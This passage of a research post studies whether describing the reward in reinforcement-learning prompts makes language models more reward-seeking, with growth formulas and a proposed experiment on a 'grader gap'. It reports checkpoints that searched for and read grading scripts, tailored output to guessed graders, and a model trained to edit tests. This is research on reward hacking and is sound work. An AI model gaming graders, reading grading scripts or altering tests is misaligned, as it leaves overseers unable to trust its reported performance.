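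The experiment also did not vary what o3's training prompts said about the reward. It shows that reward-seeking can increase during reinforcement learning, but it does not show that describing the reward contributes to the increase.

### Why varied training could favor reward-seeking

A behavior's spread during training depends on how common it is and how well it pays. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) expresses this for GRPO as

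growth per batch = c × f × A

Here f is the share of rollouts that show the behavior, A is their average advantage, and c is a constant for the training recipe. If the model reasons about the grader in 10% of rollouts, and those rollouts have an average advantage of +0.5, then f × A is 0.05. For a trick that appears in 1% of rollouts with an average advantage of +2, f × A is 0.02, so the trick grows more slowly even though its average advantage is higher.

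*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common. Training variety may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model and proposes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely.

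For example, suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 rollouts. If they all use one environment, a trick that works only there can earn reward in every rollout. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, each such trick can earn reward in only 1,000 rollouts. Working out what the grader checks can still earn reward in all 100,000, provided that what the policy learns about graders in one environment carries over to the others.

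In the *Physics of RL* model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominate even when it is very unlikely at the start. Each tenfold drop in that starting probability multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor.

Reward-seeking works across environments, but so does doing the task as intended, as long as the rewards are sound. Training on varied environments therefore favors both strategies over tricks specific to particular environments, without favoring reward-seeking over honest work. Reward-seeking gains that advantage when some graders reward something the designers didn't want, or when it is easier to learn. More variety won't remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly guesses what each grader rewards earns full reward in every new environment.

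### What scoring rules in the prompt could change

None of these results shows whether a scoring description in every prompt would make reward-seeking easier to learn, and there are reasons to expect an effect in either direction.

An accurate description of the reward could help reward-seeking get started, because attending to the grader would earn the model more reward from the first training step. MeRF's prompt includes an instruction to consider the rules while thinking.

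However, the growth formula suggests that this effect has a limit. If a behavior appears in a share f of a group's rollouts and earns g standard deviations more reward than the alternatives, its average advantage is (1 − f) × g, because the behavior also raises the group's mean. Its growth is then proportional to f × (1 − f) × g. With g constant, raising the share of rollouts that attend to the grader from 1% to 50% makes growth about 25 times as fast. At 100%, growth stops because no rollout in the group behaves differently. If a prompt makes every rollout discuss the scoring rules, GRPO therefore can't reinforce that discussion further, although it can still reinforce following the rules well.

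Whether a model learns to seek reward probably depends on whether the scoring rules change between problems. MeRF uses a fixed table of points, so the policy can learn to satisfy that table and stop reading it. If each problem has its own rubric, the policy has to read the criteria and adapt every time, which is closer to a general skill of satisfying graders. MeRF's policy recovered from reversed reward descriptions, but this is hard to interpret because a policy that pursues its actual reward and one that only tries to solve the puzzle would both learn to ignore false scores.

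Stating the reward could also plausibly make a model less likely to seek it. If the prompt states the reward, a policy can earn full reward by following the visible instructions, and it gains less from speculating about a hidden grader. According to Højmark and colleagues, early snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 during training guessed what a hypothetical grader would check and tailored their output to it, and some checkpoints in the o3 run frequently searched for the grading script and read it. Stating the reward would make much of this guessing and searching unnecessary.

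Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives this view some support. It describes reward-seeking as one of several motivations that training could favor, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Inoculation prompts, for example, can help a model with the intended motivations earn nearly as much reward as one that seeks reward. An honest description of a flawed reward might do the same. If the prompt says that only three tests count, a policy that writes code for only those three is arguably following its instructions.

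Obeying visible scoring rules could still cause trouble. A policy that learned to put such rules above the user's request would also answer 4 if the user asked for an odd number and a note in the prompt said that even numbers are rewarded. But it would not necessarily act on a belief about a grader that its prompt never mentions. The test with synthetic documents measures whether a model acts on such a belief.

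### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could train copies of the same model with the same problems, verifier and number of updates, changing only the prompt. One set would train on plain prompts and another on prompts with accurate scoring rules. A third would see the same criteria presented as advice about what makes a good answer, with no mention of points or a grader. This would separate the effect of knowing the criteria from the effect of knowing that a grader applies them.

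After training, the researchers would remove the added text and apply the contrasting-beliefs test, with the grader set against users. If training with scoring rules makes models seek reward, the models trained that way should have a larger grader gap than the other two sets. If it mainly makes them follow visible instructions, their gap should be about the same or smaller, even if they readily follow a scoring note in the prompt.

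Three random seeds for each kind of prompt would give nine trained models, or ten with the starting model. Testing three features of coding style in both directions on all ten would take 60 fine-tuned copies, fewer than the 144 that Højmark and colleagues made for o3. GPT-OSS-120B would be a sensible choice because the method has already detected changes in its grader gap. The Redwood Research version that learned to edit tests could be used to check that the method still works.

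The training problems should span many environments with different scoring rules, since a single fixed rule may give the policy little incentive to learn a general strategy. Some runs should use sound rewards and others rewards with known flaws, because reward-seeking has a clear advantage over honest work only in the flawed ones. The researchers should compare checkpoints at equal accuracy as well as at equal training time, because MeRF's descriptions made models better at their puzzles, and a more capable model might have a larger grader gap for that reason alone. They should also ask each fine-tuned copy what the grader and users prefer, to confirm that it learned the documents. This check would be incomplete, because Højmark and colleagues found that models could recall a preference when asked and still fail to use it during a task.
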